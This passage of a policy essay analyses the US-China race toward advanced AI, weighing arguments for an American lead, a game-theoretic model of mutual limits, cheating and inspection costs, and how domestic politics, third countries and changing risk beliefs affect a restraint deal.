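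Rendall and colleagues answer that a leader might not use the time that way, that China might attack before the United States could benefit from winning, and that an American monopoly could produce a dictatorship at home. Their first objection looks strong after September 2026, when the heads of leading American companies asked for a slower pace and Trump refused.

Others defend the lead for more ordinary reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that a narrower gap would help China threaten the United States with AI-enabled attacks and would send more of the economic gains to Chinese companies. An article in Townhall (2026) proposes a "competition floor", under which the two countries would work together on a few cross-border risks and America would otherwise accelerate "as hard as it can". This is consistent if one thinks the risk of disaster is low. But it gives up on restraint,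 and if the risk is closer to 30% than 10%, shared warnings about hackers won't do much to reduce it.

Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), question whether the leading AI developer would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that nuclear deterrence would have to fail first, and that the advantage wouldn't necessarily follow if AI spread gradually through the economy, as the technology of the Industrial Revolution did.

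A more pessimistic reply is that both governments could understand all of this and race anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "suicide region", where each country expects the race to leave it worse off but expects to be even worse off if the other wins. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* explains that the risk of extinction falls on everyone while the prize goes only to the winner. A voluntary pause doesn't help because it leaves those incentives unchanged. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would agree that promises aren't enough, so they want verification and penalties that would make racing less attractive.

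### What the model leaves out

The illustration compares a race with a limit that both sides obey. It leaves out cheating, which could prevent a deal even when both sides would gain from one. In the fourth case, the United States gains 23.8 from a mutual limit, but it might gain more if only China obeyed the limit.

To prevent this in an example from Gan's model, inspectors would need only about a 32% chance of catching a cheating country in time. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and secretly breaking the deal without being caught in time is worth 3.2. A country caught in time ends up in the race, so with a higher chance of detection, keeping the deal is the better choice.

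Inspection gets harder as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. At the start, a secret Chinese programme would need 12 months to catch up with the paused American models. After two years it would need less than six, leaving the United States less time to notice and respond. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after about 19 months. If it cost half as much, the deal could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, there would be no deal at all. Plan A's five-year pause would need better terms than these.

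Convergence in actual ability makes a restraint deal harder. In Gan's example, if China were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the United States, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no deal would be possible. Cooperation also becomes shorter when the leader is more confident, lasting up to three months if the leader expects to end up with 60% of the control in an open race, compared with 19 months if it expects 50%. These figures depend on inputs that Gan chose for illustration, but they support the view that beliefs about who will win matter greatly.

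Domestic politics could make a deal more or less likely. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents have to think about the next election, which can conflict with the country's long-term interest. AI companies could block a deal that was good for the United States as a whole. But voters could force a president to accept one that the model predicts the government would refuse. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, ran the poll and employs some of the paper's authors. In China, security officials might reject foreign inspectors even if Xi wanted a deal.

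Other countries could make a limit pointless. Suppose both governments fear disaster, but half of the risk would remain under a limit because someone else might build AGI. The American gain of 23.8 then becomes a loss of 3.2, and China would have to compensate the United States. But fear of a third country could also lead Washington and Beijing to work together to stop that country, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against the spread of nuclear weapons.

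Finally, beliefs can change after the two sides sign. If safety research during the pause convinced both governments that the risk had fallen from 30% to 10%, the fourth case would turn back into the third and the United States would want to leave. That would be fine if they were right about the risk, but a few years without a serious accident could also persuade them, even if AI were no safer. A breakthrough in Chinese chips could also end a deal by convincing Beijing that it would win. A serious accident could instead make a limit acceptable to governments that had rejected it a month earlier.
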